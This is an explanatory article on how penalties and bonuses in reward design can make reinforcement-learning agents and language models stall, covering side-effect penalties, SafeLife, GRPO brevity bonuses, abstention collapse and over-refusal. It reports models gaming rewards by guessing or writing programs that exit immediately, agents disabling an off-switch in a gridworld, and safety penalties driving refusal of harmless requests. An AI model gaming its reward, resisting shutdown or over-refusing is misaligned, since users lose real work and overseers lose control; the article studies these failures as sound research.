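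### Exploration bonuses that hold an agent in place

An exploration bonus got Malegaonkar and colleagues' agents moving again, but such a bonus can also make an agent stall. One common version trains a network to predict what the agent will observe next and rewards the agent more when the prediction error is larger. In an ordinary room, the errors shrink as the network learns, and so does the bonus. A television showing random images remains unpredictable, so an agent can keep collecting the bonus by staying in front of it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

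The calculation is the same as for waiting beside the goal. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, and no bonus along the route. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth about 0.61 at the start. If watching a television gives a bonus of more than about 0.006 per step, watching it forever is worth more than reaching the goal and becomes the best policy. Lowering the weight on the bonus fixes this, but if the weight is too low, the bonus may no longer get the agent to explore.

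A potential would avoid the dilemma, but the theorem requires a fixed number for each state, and an exploration bonus for the same state changes as the agent learns. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) traces attempts to loosen this requirement. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that potentials can change over time without affecting the best policy. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward into a changing potential, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can alter the best policy. Their own method, PIES, gradually lowers the weight on the hint so that it has no effect by the end of training. ANYmal's curriculum instead raised the weight on its penalties during training, because the penalties were part of what the designers wanted, whereas a hint is only needed while the agent is learning.

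*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the approach to bonuses that depend on the agent's history as well as its current state. The total shaping reward should not depend on what the agent does. In episodes with a time limit, one way to achieve this is to give the bonus as usual and subtract the full amount on the last step, adjusted for discounting. An agent that watched the television would then end up with no more reward than one that went straight to the goal.

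The penalty that cancels the earlier shaping rewards can be very large, however, because it comes late and discounting shrinks its value. If an agent collects 0.02 per step at γ = 0.99, the penalty has to be about 3.5 after 100 steps and about 300 after 500. A perfect optimiser would account for this from the start, but a learner would have to predict a large penalty hundreds of steps ahead, which could make training unreliable, as the late reward did for Rudin and colleagues.

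## What do penalties on side effects do to an agent's willingness to act?

Unlike a potential-based shaping reward, an impact penalty is meant to change the best policy. The aim is for the agent to do its task without needless damage, including damage that nobody thought to list. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), for example, an agent crossing a room should walk around a vase even if the shortest path goes through it, but an agent making an omelette should still break the eggs.

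Side effects are still a problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks and found that 15.2 per cent of runs had side effects the user had not authorized. Among runs that achieved the goal, the rate was 12.8 per cent.

### Why doing nothing incurs no penalty

An impact penalty compares the state the agent has produced with a baseline state:

reward = task reward − w × distance from the baseline

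Measuring side effects against the starting state, the obvious baseline, also penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. With this baseline and a penalty for making states unreachable, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been irreversible.

Another baseline is the state that would have existed if the agent had never acted. This causes a different problem when the agent has to save a vase from falling off a belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent keeps being penalized for the difference after saving it. Several versions of the penalty led the agent to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

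The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by comparing the actual outcome only with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its latest step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline partly because it gives no penalty for not acting.

With either inaction baseline, the agent's behavior is compared with doing nothing, so an idle agent has zero penalty. A high enough weight on the penalty will therefore make idling the best policy, unless some useful policy also has no measured impact.

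### Two measures of impact

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by how many states the agent can no longer reach. If R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x, their relative reachability penalty is

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

where the sum runs over all N states. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can ever get to s and 0 if it cannot. A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.

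Their worked example has two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both intact, the agent can reach all four states. After breaking the first vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking the second vase as well leaves one reachable state and raises the total penalty to 3/4. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 for breaking one vase or a hundred.

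Relative reachability does distinguish one vase from a hundred, but not by much. With any number of vases, breaking k of them makes a fraction 1 − (1/2)ᵏ of the states unreachable, so the first vase alone incurs half the maximum penalty. This can produce an abrupt switch. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each of ten eggs it breaks, and nothing else in its world can change. Without discounting, its returns are:

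| Eggs broken | Task reward | Penalty before weighting | Return at w = 9 | Return at w = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.969 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.999 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The agent breaks all ten eggs at weights up to about 10 and none above that. No weight makes it stop at five, because the later eggs add so little to the penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a second measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP). It asks how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of these goals, which can be random numbers attached to states. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted return the agent could get on that goal after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the reward becomes

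reward = task reward − w × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Turner and colleagues call these goals "auxiliary reward functions", a different sense of the phrase from the one used so far. The agent never receives these rewards, which serve only to calculate the penalty. That penalty is the auxiliary reward in the usual sense.

The idea is that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so the penalty should register the damage even if nobody chose a goal with vases in mind. AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalized only losses, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, since staying on increases what it can achieve. But as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, AUP protects the agent's own options. Harm to someone else counts only if it also affects what the agent could do later.

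### A crate in a corner

One of the 2019 gridworlds has a crate between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the crate into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it somewhere harmless. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. The agent isn't told that the corner is bad, but the evaluation subtracts 2 if the crate ends up there.

Without a penalty, the agent took the shortest route. With 30 random goals and a weight of 0.67, it reached the goal by the harmless route, and as few as five random goals were enough. The agent caused the side effect again when the weight was too small, and it never entered the goal when the weight was above 1.

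The limit of 1 follows from the formula. Entering the goal ends the episode, so the agent can earn nothing more on any of its other goals. Every Qᵢ falls to zero, which makes the penalty equal to the scaling term and the ratio equal to 1. The final step therefore earns 1 − w, which is negative once w exceeds 1. This happens regardless of the crate. Even an agent that had found a harmless route would stop outside the goal, because the measure penalizes finishing the task as heavily as being switched off.

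A wide range of weights still works, because taking the harmless route reduces the agent's reward only slightly. If that route took two extra steps, the agent would lose only 0.8 per cent of its discounted reward at the discount factor used, 0.996. A small penalty on the corner is enough to outweigh that loss.

In another of the gridworlds, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling an off-switch, and the best outcome is to leave the switch alone. The simplest version of AUP left it alone only at weights above 1. This version compares each action with doing nothing for one step, after which the agent could still disable the switch. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 per step for staying on, disabling the switch therefore gets a penalty of only 1 before scaling, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250. A version that looked further ahead left the switch alone at a weight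 of 0.67.

Krakovna and colleagues also report success in a task with a crate, using a reward of 50 for the goal and a penalty of 1 per move. For each version of the side-effect penalty, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure that included the side effect. This is a fair way to compare penalties, but a designer who could measure the side effect would have less need of a general penalty. The results show that a good weight existed, but they don't show that a designer could find it without knowing what to look for.

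### The SafeLife experiments

Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test, SafeLife, on Conway's Game of Life (*SafeLife 1.0*, 2019). In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid and can create or remove cells next to it. In removal tasks, the agent earns 1 for each unwanted red cell it clears. In creation tasks, it earns 3 for each new cell in a marked area. It earns nothing for green patterns, but they are fragile and often in its way.

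The evaluation scores side effects by running each level with and without the agent and measuring how far the green cells would have to move to turn one result into the other. It averages samples from 1,000 further steps to smooth out random variation. An idle agent scores zero on any level without random elements. Agents do not receive this score during training, because they could then learn to protect green cells rather than to avoid damage in general.

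Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports sweeps in which many agents trained on the same tasks with different penalty weights. It combines the results for creation into one score:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

The first term of the score gives points for doing the task, and the second gives points for finishing quickly, in an episode of up to 1,000 steps. If reward and side effects each run from 0 to 1, a perfect agent scores just under 100. An agent that does nothing for the whole episode scores 0. A side-effect score of 0.375 cancels all the points for completing the task.

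In the removal sweep, the exact weight made little difference as long as it was small. Once it passed about 0.35, performance dropped quickly and side effects at first got worse. Side effects then soon fell to near zero, because the agents had stopped attempting the task. No setting gave both high performance and low side effects.

A perfect optimiser would not behave quite like this, because raising the weight can never make it choose a policy with a larger penalty. Either the agents were failing to find the best policies, or the penalty in training measured something different from the side-effect score. The second problem certainly affected Wainwright and Eckersley's own agents, whose penalty counted every cell that differed from its starting state. Some of their levels contain spawners, which randomly produce yellow cells. At a weight of 0.5, removal agents disturbed the green patterns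 slightly less but destroyed yellow cells as fast as they appeared, because this brought the level closer to its starting state. The side-effect score for yellow cells rose from 0.09 to 0.91.

In the creation sweep, agents could get fairly high rewards or low side effects, but not both. Every trained agent had a negative combined score and did worse than an agent that does nothing.

Wainwright and Eckersley's published averages for the same two tasks show similar results. The last column contains values calculated from those averages with the sweep's formula, counting only side effects on green patterns.

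| Task | Weight | Share of task done | Side effects (green) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 23 |
| Removal | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 7 |
| Removal | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Removal | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −1 |
| Creation | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | −15 |
| Creation | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | −15 |
| Creation | 1 | 0.29 | 0.23 | −24 |
| Creation | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | −12 |

These weights are not comparable with the 0.35 in the sweep, for which Weights & Biases gives no baseline. The decline was gentler in levels without spawners, where removal agents still completed 53 per cent of the task at a weight of 2, with side effects down from 0.27 to 0.10.

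The finding that creation agents are worse than nothing also depends on the scoring formula, a weighted sum that multiplies side effects by 200. By the averages in the table, the creation agent trained without a penalty would beat an idle one if that weight were less than about 146. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects normally uses inaction as a reference point for measuring impact, not for judging performance. The SafeLife score uses it for both, so the choice of weight also determines how good an agent must be to be worth running.

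In the navigation task, the agent only has to reach an exit. It can walk through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones, which soon grow back. Weights & Biases varied both the penalty weight and the discount factor, and the discount factor had only a weak effect on the score. Larger weights tended to reduce side effects but left them substantial, and the agents did not reliably learn to take the yellow route at any weight. In the 2019 tests, even a weight of 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64.0 to 6.7 per cent, and a weight of 0.2 cut it to 3.4 per cent, but neither reduced side effects.

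### Does a better measure help?

The crude penalty in the 2019 tests treats pushing a crate one cell to the left much like destroying a pattern for good. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) replaced it with AUP. SafeLife has billions of states, far too many to attach random goals to each one. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which served as the only extra goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal and 3.9 million steps on the task, with the penalty weight rising from 0.001 to 0.1.

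The comparison was with PPO trained on the task reward alone:

| Task | Reward | Side effects relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, few green cells | higher than PPO | 27.8% |
| Removal | about the same | about 75% |
| Creation, more green cells | lower than PPO | 63% |
| Creation with spawners | 111% of PPO | 39% |

On the last of these tasks, an agent penalised for every change from the starting state usually earned no reward at all. AUP did better on both measures than an agent with no penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have sped up learning by acting as a shaping reward. The size of the benefit is less certain, because they tested the agents on their training levels and results varied with which levels the program generated. In further runs on the first task, AUP with the same settings had just over half as many side effects as PPO, compared with 27.8 per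 cent as many in the earlier runs.

They then tried final weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 on that task. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely.

The better measure made room for weights that reduce damage and still let the agent work, as the break-even formula would lead us to expect. A good measure assigns little impact to a careful policy, so it takes a higher weight to make idling better than that policy, while a careless policy still gets a large penalty. A high enough weight still stops the agent, because AUP assigns a little impact to almost anything that changes what the agent can do next. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) prove for a descendant of AUP that, under mild conditions, some finite weight makes the agent always choose the baseline action. They adjust the weight during use, raising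 it after harm and lowering it otherwise.

Agents in SafeLife may sometimes stop acting because they fail to learn a better policy. Turner and colleagues say that if the weight is too large, the agent has no time to adapt its policy and chooses inaction to escape the penalty, so they raised the weight slowly. If the agent trained at a weight of 0.1 outscored an idle agent when both were scored at a weight of 1, that would confirm this explanation.

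### Is inaction a safe default?

Some stalls may be acceptable. If the weight is too high, the designer loses time but can lower it and try again, whereas correcting the reward won't undo an injury or damage to expensive equipment. In the 2019 work, Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a series of rounds in which designers watch the agent and correct the reward. They suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough.

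This works well for the crate. As the weight falls below 1, the agent starts going to its goal by the harmless route. It would work badly in SafeLife's removal task. There, the agent does nothing when the weight is well above 0.35. When the weight is well below 0.35, it does most of the task but has nearly the same side effects as an agent with no penalty. The designer would see no careful stage in between, so the first policy to beat idling as the weight falls may still do a lot of damage.

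Lowering the weight gradually also works only if the agent responds to the change, and an agent that has learned to stand still may keep doing so even after acting has become worthwhile. Training a new agent at each weight would avoid this problem but require much more training.

A high penalty also faces a commercial objection, because nobody will buy an agent that does nothing, and a competitor can sell one with a lower penalty. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that where AUP reduces performance, developers may have an incentive to "cut corners" on safety. Their results weaken the objection for tasks where the penalty did not reduce performance, but on the creation task with more green cells, the cautious agent earned less reward and took longer, with episodes of about 780 steps against 472. The safety of a default of inaction therefore depends on the developer's willingness to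 keep the weight high while the agent is losing customers.

The more basic objection is that doing nothing can be harmful. Wainwright and Eckersley give the example of an agent driving a car. If its baseline is to stop acting, taking its hands off the wheel may appear to be the least disruptive option. Krakovna and colleagues note a further problem on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a baseline in which the car crashes, so the agent incurs no penalty for the spill, even though the penalty was designed to catch such small damage. The penalty would also discourage the steering that prevents the crash.

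Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline for the car, such as following the road, but say that it is hard to define one that suits every task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes another option, which Kosoy proposed in 2021. The agent can hand any decision to a human, and the baseline is the performance of an agent that always does so. On a winding road, handing control to a human who is ready to drive is much safer than letting go of the wheel.

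## Does the same failure occur in language models?

A language model always produces some text, so its idle policy is a response that takes almost no work. It might guess a number instead of solving the problem, write a program that exits immediately, refuse the request, or say "I don't know". Any of these can be the right response to some prompts, but a model that responds this way to nearly all prompts has stalled.

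Researchers have produced such stalls in language models with bonuses for qualities such as brevity and with penalties for wrong answers. Both kinds of auxiliary reward have a break-even weight, as they do for robots. But a widely used training method rescales the rewards, which can completely cancel the effect of the weight.

### Learning from groups of answers

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight, and a program scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. How strongly it does so depends on each answer's advantage:

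advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards are spread. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. Each answer is a whole episode with one reward at the end, so the return equals that reward without discounting.

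### When a guess earns more than a solution

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that can earn a task reward for a correct answer and an auxiliary reward for something easier. On a given prompt, the model can follow an easy strategy, a hard strategy or a useless one that earns nothing. With probability η, the easy and hard strategies each earn both rewards. Otherwise, the easy strategy earns only the auxiliary reward, while the hard one earns the task reward with probability ρ and nothing the rest of the time.

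If the auxiliary reward has weight w, the easy strategy earns η + w on average, and the hard one earns η + (1 − η)ρ + wη. The two are equal when w = ρ, the hard strategy's success rate. With ρ = 0.9, η = 0.1 and equal weights (w = 1), the easy strategy earns 1.10 and the hard one 1.01. On a problem that the model solves three times in ten, any weight above 0.3 makes the easy strategy better.

The theorem covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives a higher reward for one success than for none. Under such a rule, GRPO ends up always using the easy strategy, wherever it starts, as long as η and ρ are below 1. The proof assumes a single prompt, rewards of 0 or 1, and updates that follow their average instead of varying with the sampled answers. The same result holds for Dr. GRPO.

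The easy strategy is the best policy under these rewards, so a perfect optimiser would choose it too. But early training can mislead a designer. In one calculation with ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the model initially used the hard strategy 45 per cent of the time and the easy one 5 per cent. The hard strategy became more common at first, and the easy one took over only later.

Li and colleagues then trained two open models, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. The auxiliary reward was 1 for any answer shorter than 200 tokens. Tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes. The table shows the average answer length in tokens and pass@4, the share of new problems for which at least one of four answers was right.

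| Training reward | Pass@4 (1.7B) | Length (1.7B) | Pass@4 (4B) | Length (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 0.202 | 40 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 0.453 | 220 | 0.581 | 175 |

With equal weights, both models stopped working through the problems and gave only a final number. When asked for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, for example, the smaller model answered 1. The correct answer is 4, which the model trained on correctness alone found in 205 tokens.

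The larger model's guesses still scored higher than the starting model's answers, 0.220 against 0.076, probably because training and testing limited answers to 512 tokens. The starting model's answers averaged 497 tokens, so many of them must have been cut off before they finished. A designer who compared the stalled model only with the starting model would conclude that training had worked.

Some correct answers are short. Li and colleagues also tried a bonus for negative final answers, which were correct on only about 5 per cent of problems. With equal weights, both models gave negative answers almost every time, and pass@4 fell to 0.026 for the smaller model and 0.041 for the larger one.

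In programming tasks, researchers added a bonus for programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which was too fast for any correct program. The smaller model then solved none of the test problems, and 98 per cent of its programs exited immediately. For the larger model, 91 per cent of programs exited immediately, and its pass@4 was 0.108, compared with 0.593 after training on correctness alone.

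A model with 30 billion parameters took longer to fail. With the bonus for negative answers, it kept up with correctness-only training for most of the run, then dropped to an accuracy of 0.044, compared with 0.708 without the bonus. With the brevity bonus, its typical answer fell from 586 tokens to 9 early in training, but it recovered and finished with an accuracy of 0.579.

### Why a smaller weight may not help

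Li and colleagues tried lowering the weight on the bonus for negative answers, using values between 0.1 and 0.5 out of a total weight of 1. At every setting, the smaller model ended up giving negative answers almost every time, although this took longer at lower weights. Its accuracy was 0.02 to 0.03 instead of 0.31.

The larger model avoided this collapse at a weight of 0.1. It reached a pass@4 of 0.616 and gave negative answers only 4 per cent of the time. But the same weight on brevity made both models stall, so whether a weight is safe may depend on both the model and the bonus.

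Readers can use the published averages to check whether the reward or the learning caused the stall. The table compares the stalled models with the models trained only on correctness, using the reward that the stalled models were trained on to score both.

| Model and bonus | Weight on bonus | Stalled model's score | Correctness-only model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, brevity | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
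| 1.7B, brevity | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 4B, brevity | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 4B, brevity | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 1.7B, negative answers | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 1.7B, negative answers | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

At a weight of 0.1, the correctness-only models score higher in every row, so better policies existed than the ones the stalled models learned. At 0.5, the reward itself seems to favour stalling, although an untested policy might score higher. The 4B model that received the brevity bonus only for correct answers comes close, with a score of 0.57.

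GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps explain the failures at 0.1. Suppose the task reward has a weight of 1, all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, and four of them are short. The short answers earn w and the others earn 0. The mean is w/2 and so is the standard deviation, which makes the advantages

(w − w/2)/(w/2) = +1 and (0 − w/2)/(w/2) = −1

for every positive w. A weight of 0.001 teaches the model to be brief just as strongly as a weight of 1. If only one of the eight wrong answers is short, its advantage is even larger, about 2.65.

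The weight matters again once a group contains a correct answer. Suppose w = 0.1 and the group has one long correct answer, three short wrong ones and four long wrong ones. The correct answer's advantage is about 2.62, while the short wrong answers get about −0.20 and the long wrong ones about −0.51, so training now makes the short wrong answers less likely.

Groups with no correct answer are common early in training. The smaller model got about 6.8 per cent of its answers right at the start. If it had the same chance of being right on every problem, all eight answers in a group would be wrong 57 per cent of the time. Since some problems are harder than others, the true figure is higher.

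Li and colleagues calculated how this affects the safe range of weights in their simplified model, with groups of eight and no answers that earn both rewards. The table gives the largest auxiliary weight at which the model still settles on the hard strategy when the task reward's weight is 1.

| Hard strategy's success rate | Without division | GRPO, hard strategy common at first | GRPO, easy strategy common at first |
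|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

Without the division, the largest safe weight is the break-even weight. The division raises GRPO's limit on problems the model usually solves and lowers it on problems the model usually fails. In the last cell, the model chose the easy strategy even at a weight of 0.001. Most training sets contain some hard problems, so a single weight may be safe for part of the set and unsafe for the rest.

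Removing the division would restore the weight's effect, but the designer would still have to choose a weight below the break-even point. Training with Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, made both models guess when correctness and brevity had equal weights.

### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is right

Li and colleagues' remedy is gating, which pays the auxiliary reward only if the answer is correct. With correctness and brevity each scored as 0 or 1, their formula is

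reward = correct × (1 + λ × short)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, they therefore earn the same reward, and training on them no longer pushes the model toward guessing. Li and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, GRPO settles on the hard strategy for every positive λ, provided that strategy sometimes succeeds.

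Gating shortened answers by 33 per cent in the smaller model and 44 per cent in the larger one, compared with training on correctness alone. Pass@4 fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. The exact value of λ mattered little; the smaller model's accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as λ rose from 0.25 to 4.

Rewarding only answers that are both correct and short worked much worse. Under this rule, a long correct answer earns nothing, so the easiest way to get any reward is to guess and sometimes be right. Both models went back to nine-token answers.

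Gating still leaves a problem when every answer in a group is correct. If four of eight answers are short, dividing by the standard deviation again produces advantages of +1 and −1, whatever the value of λ. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models trained on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. It starts from GDPO, a version of GRPO that divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the rewards together.

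Suppose all eight answers are correct and one has a brevity score 0.01 lower than the rest. GDPO gives that answer a combined score of −2.47. Each wrong answer gets −1.87 in a group with four wrong answers and four correct answers with full brevity scores. The model therefore learns to avoid a trivial difference in length more strongly than it learns to avoid a mistake.

Leng and colleagues' method adjusts the auxiliary scores as little as possible while meeting two conditions. An answer with a higher task reward must never get a lower auxiliary score, and answers with the maximum task reward must all get the same one. A short correct answer therefore can't score higher than a long correct one, though brevity can still add to a correct answer's advantage over a wrong one.

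On Qwen3-4B-Base, the new method raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 41.3 to 48.8. Dropping the auxiliary rewards that depended on the task reward gave a similar gain in mathematics but lowered the writing score by 5.3 points, whereas the new method raised it by 6.3. Halving the weights on those rewards helped mathematics far less than dropping them. Leng and colleagues' models had not stalled, since they still solved many problems, but the auxiliary rewards were limiting their performance.

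### When "I don't know" earns more than an answer

Language models often give false answers with confidence. One remedy is to give +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining (saying "I don't know") and −c for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

p > c/(1 + c)

A perfect optimiser therefore answers only when its confidence is above 50 per cent for c = 1, 75 per cent for c = 3 and 90 per cent for c = 9. It would abstain on every question only if its confidence never exceeded the threshold.

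A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer seems to work reasonably well. *TruthRL* (2025) found that a reward with two levels soon reduced abstention to nearly zero, while a reward with three levels (1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer) preserved some abstention. With two levels, the reward for abstaining can't fall between the rewards for wrong and right answers.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) finds that under Reinforced Hesitation, a method that varies the penalty for wrong answers, models answer more selectively as the penalty rises. In one example, wrong answers fell from 48.4 to 7.8 per cent and abstentions rose from 0 to 70.3 per cent. If every response was right, wrong or an abstention, right answers fell from about 52 to 22 per cent. Whether this was too cautious depends on the penalty. For a model with a 52 per cent chance of being right, abstaining is better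 when the penalty c is above about 1.07.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested penalties on both sides of the break-even point, using a model that got 70.1 per cent of grade-school mathematics problems right when it answered. If the model can't tell which of its answers are wrong, the break-even penalty is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3 per cent of problems in both runs. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering in the only run, even though that penalty is slightly above break-even.

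The amount of practice may explain this. A penalty of 3 requires an accuracy of 75 per cent, and the model needed to improve by only 5 percentage points to reach that level before it gave up answering. The walking robot described earlier also needed enough practice before it stopped moving.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation in a logic task where the model had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of rules. Answering "yes" earned a fixed reward even without a valid proof, while answering "no" earned a reward only if a program accepted the supporting work. In a control version, the reward for "no" was random, with the same average as at the start of training, so better work earned nothing extra.

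Bottman and Oblomkov ran nine matched pairs in which the false claim initially earned more. In the normal version, five models finished by giving the honest answer at least 60 per cent of the time, two ended in between and two collapsed. In the control version, all nine collapsed. Practice can therefore keep a learner that starts close to break-even from collapsing, although they did not run this control for abstention.

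A model can also stop answering questions it would do well on. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces this to changes that affect all questions at once. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20 per cent chance. With c = 4.5, answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy answers only the easy questions and earns an average of 0.225 per question overall.

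A model that starts by answering everything loses 1.475 per question. If it hasn't learned to tell easy questions from hard ones, answering less often raises its average reward, so it stops answering the easy ones too. The reward rises towards zero as this happens, so the training curve looks like progress. Once the model almost never answers, it has few chances to learn which questions it should answer.

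Che and colleagues reproduced this failure in Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual questions. They made the model begin each response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering questions it could answer well fell from almost 1 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time.

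They then repeated the training but removed the reward's influence on the updates for hard questions. The model kept answering the questions it knew, which shows that the hard questions had caused the collapse. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps and didn't start again for about 6,000 steps. These training sets were deliberately made so hard that answering every question would lose reward, so the results don't mean that every penalty for errors has this effect.

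Dividing by the standard deviation can also change the confidence threshold. Suppose a model answers once in a group of eight and abstains the other seven times. The answer's advantage is about +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of c. GRPO then favours answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, which makes the model too bold if c = 9 was meant to require 90 per cent confidence. Che and colleagues did not use this division in their experiments on the full models, so it did not cause those collapses.

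Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. A designer can then hide answers below a chosen threshold when people use the model. With confidence between 0 and 1, and correct equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their training reward is

2 × correct + 1 − (correct − confidence)²

The first term rewards right answers and the squared term penalizes misjudged confidence. Because the model can't abstain during training, it can't learn to abstain on everything. In the 1.5B model, the share of questions answered after applying the threshold rose from 47 per cent to about 80 per cent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so they have not shown that the model could state it reliably in words.

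The threshold can also vary between requests. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) states a threshold in the prompt and bases the penalty for errors on it.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can create a similar incentive to refuse. Suppose a model earns 1 for helping with a harmless request, loses c for helping with a harmful one and earns 0 for refusing. If the request has a probability h of being harmful, helping earns (1 − h) − ch, so the model should help only when

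h < 1/(1 + c)

With c = 9, the model should refuse any request with more than a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. With c = 99, the limit is 1 per cent. A large penalty can therefore cause over-refusal, in which the model turns down many harmless requests that look a little like harmful ones.

A penalty d for refusing harmless requests raises the limit to (1 + d)/(1 + d + c). With c = 9 and d = 1, the limit rises from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent. The model then refuses fewer harmless requests but also helps with more harmful ones, unless it gets better at telling them apart.

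*Abstain-R1* (2026) tested a penalty of this kind on a mix of answerable questions and questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. It set the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions at 0, 0.5 or 1. With no penalty, the model was best at refusing unanswerable questions, but it also refused many answerable ones, and its accuracy on those fell sharply. A penalty of 1 produced fewer false refusals and higher accuracy than 0.5, and the model still handled unanswerable questions well.

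The finished model refused 68.1 per cent of unanswerable questions and 20.4 per cent of answerable ones. The test concerned missing information, so it is only indirect evidence about safety training. Harmful requests may be easier or harder for a model to recognize than unanswerable questions.

### Staying close to the starting model

Designers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, called a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability after training to its probability before, averaged over the trained model's responses. The starting model's KL penalty is zero, so it corresponds to the idle policy.

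Che and colleagues show why the KL penalty may not stop a model from abstaining on everything. Suppose the starting model answers 88 per cent of questions and abstains on the rest. Abstaining every time then has a KL penalty of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, before weighting. With a weight of 0.05, the top of the range that Che and colleagues describe as typical, the penalty is only about 0.11.

With the easy and hard questions from the earlier example and c = 4.5, the starting model loses about 1.3 per question if it answers both kinds equally often. So abstaining on every question is better than keeping the starting model unless the KL weight is above about 0.6. Answering only the easy questions would be even better, but the model has to learn to recognize them.

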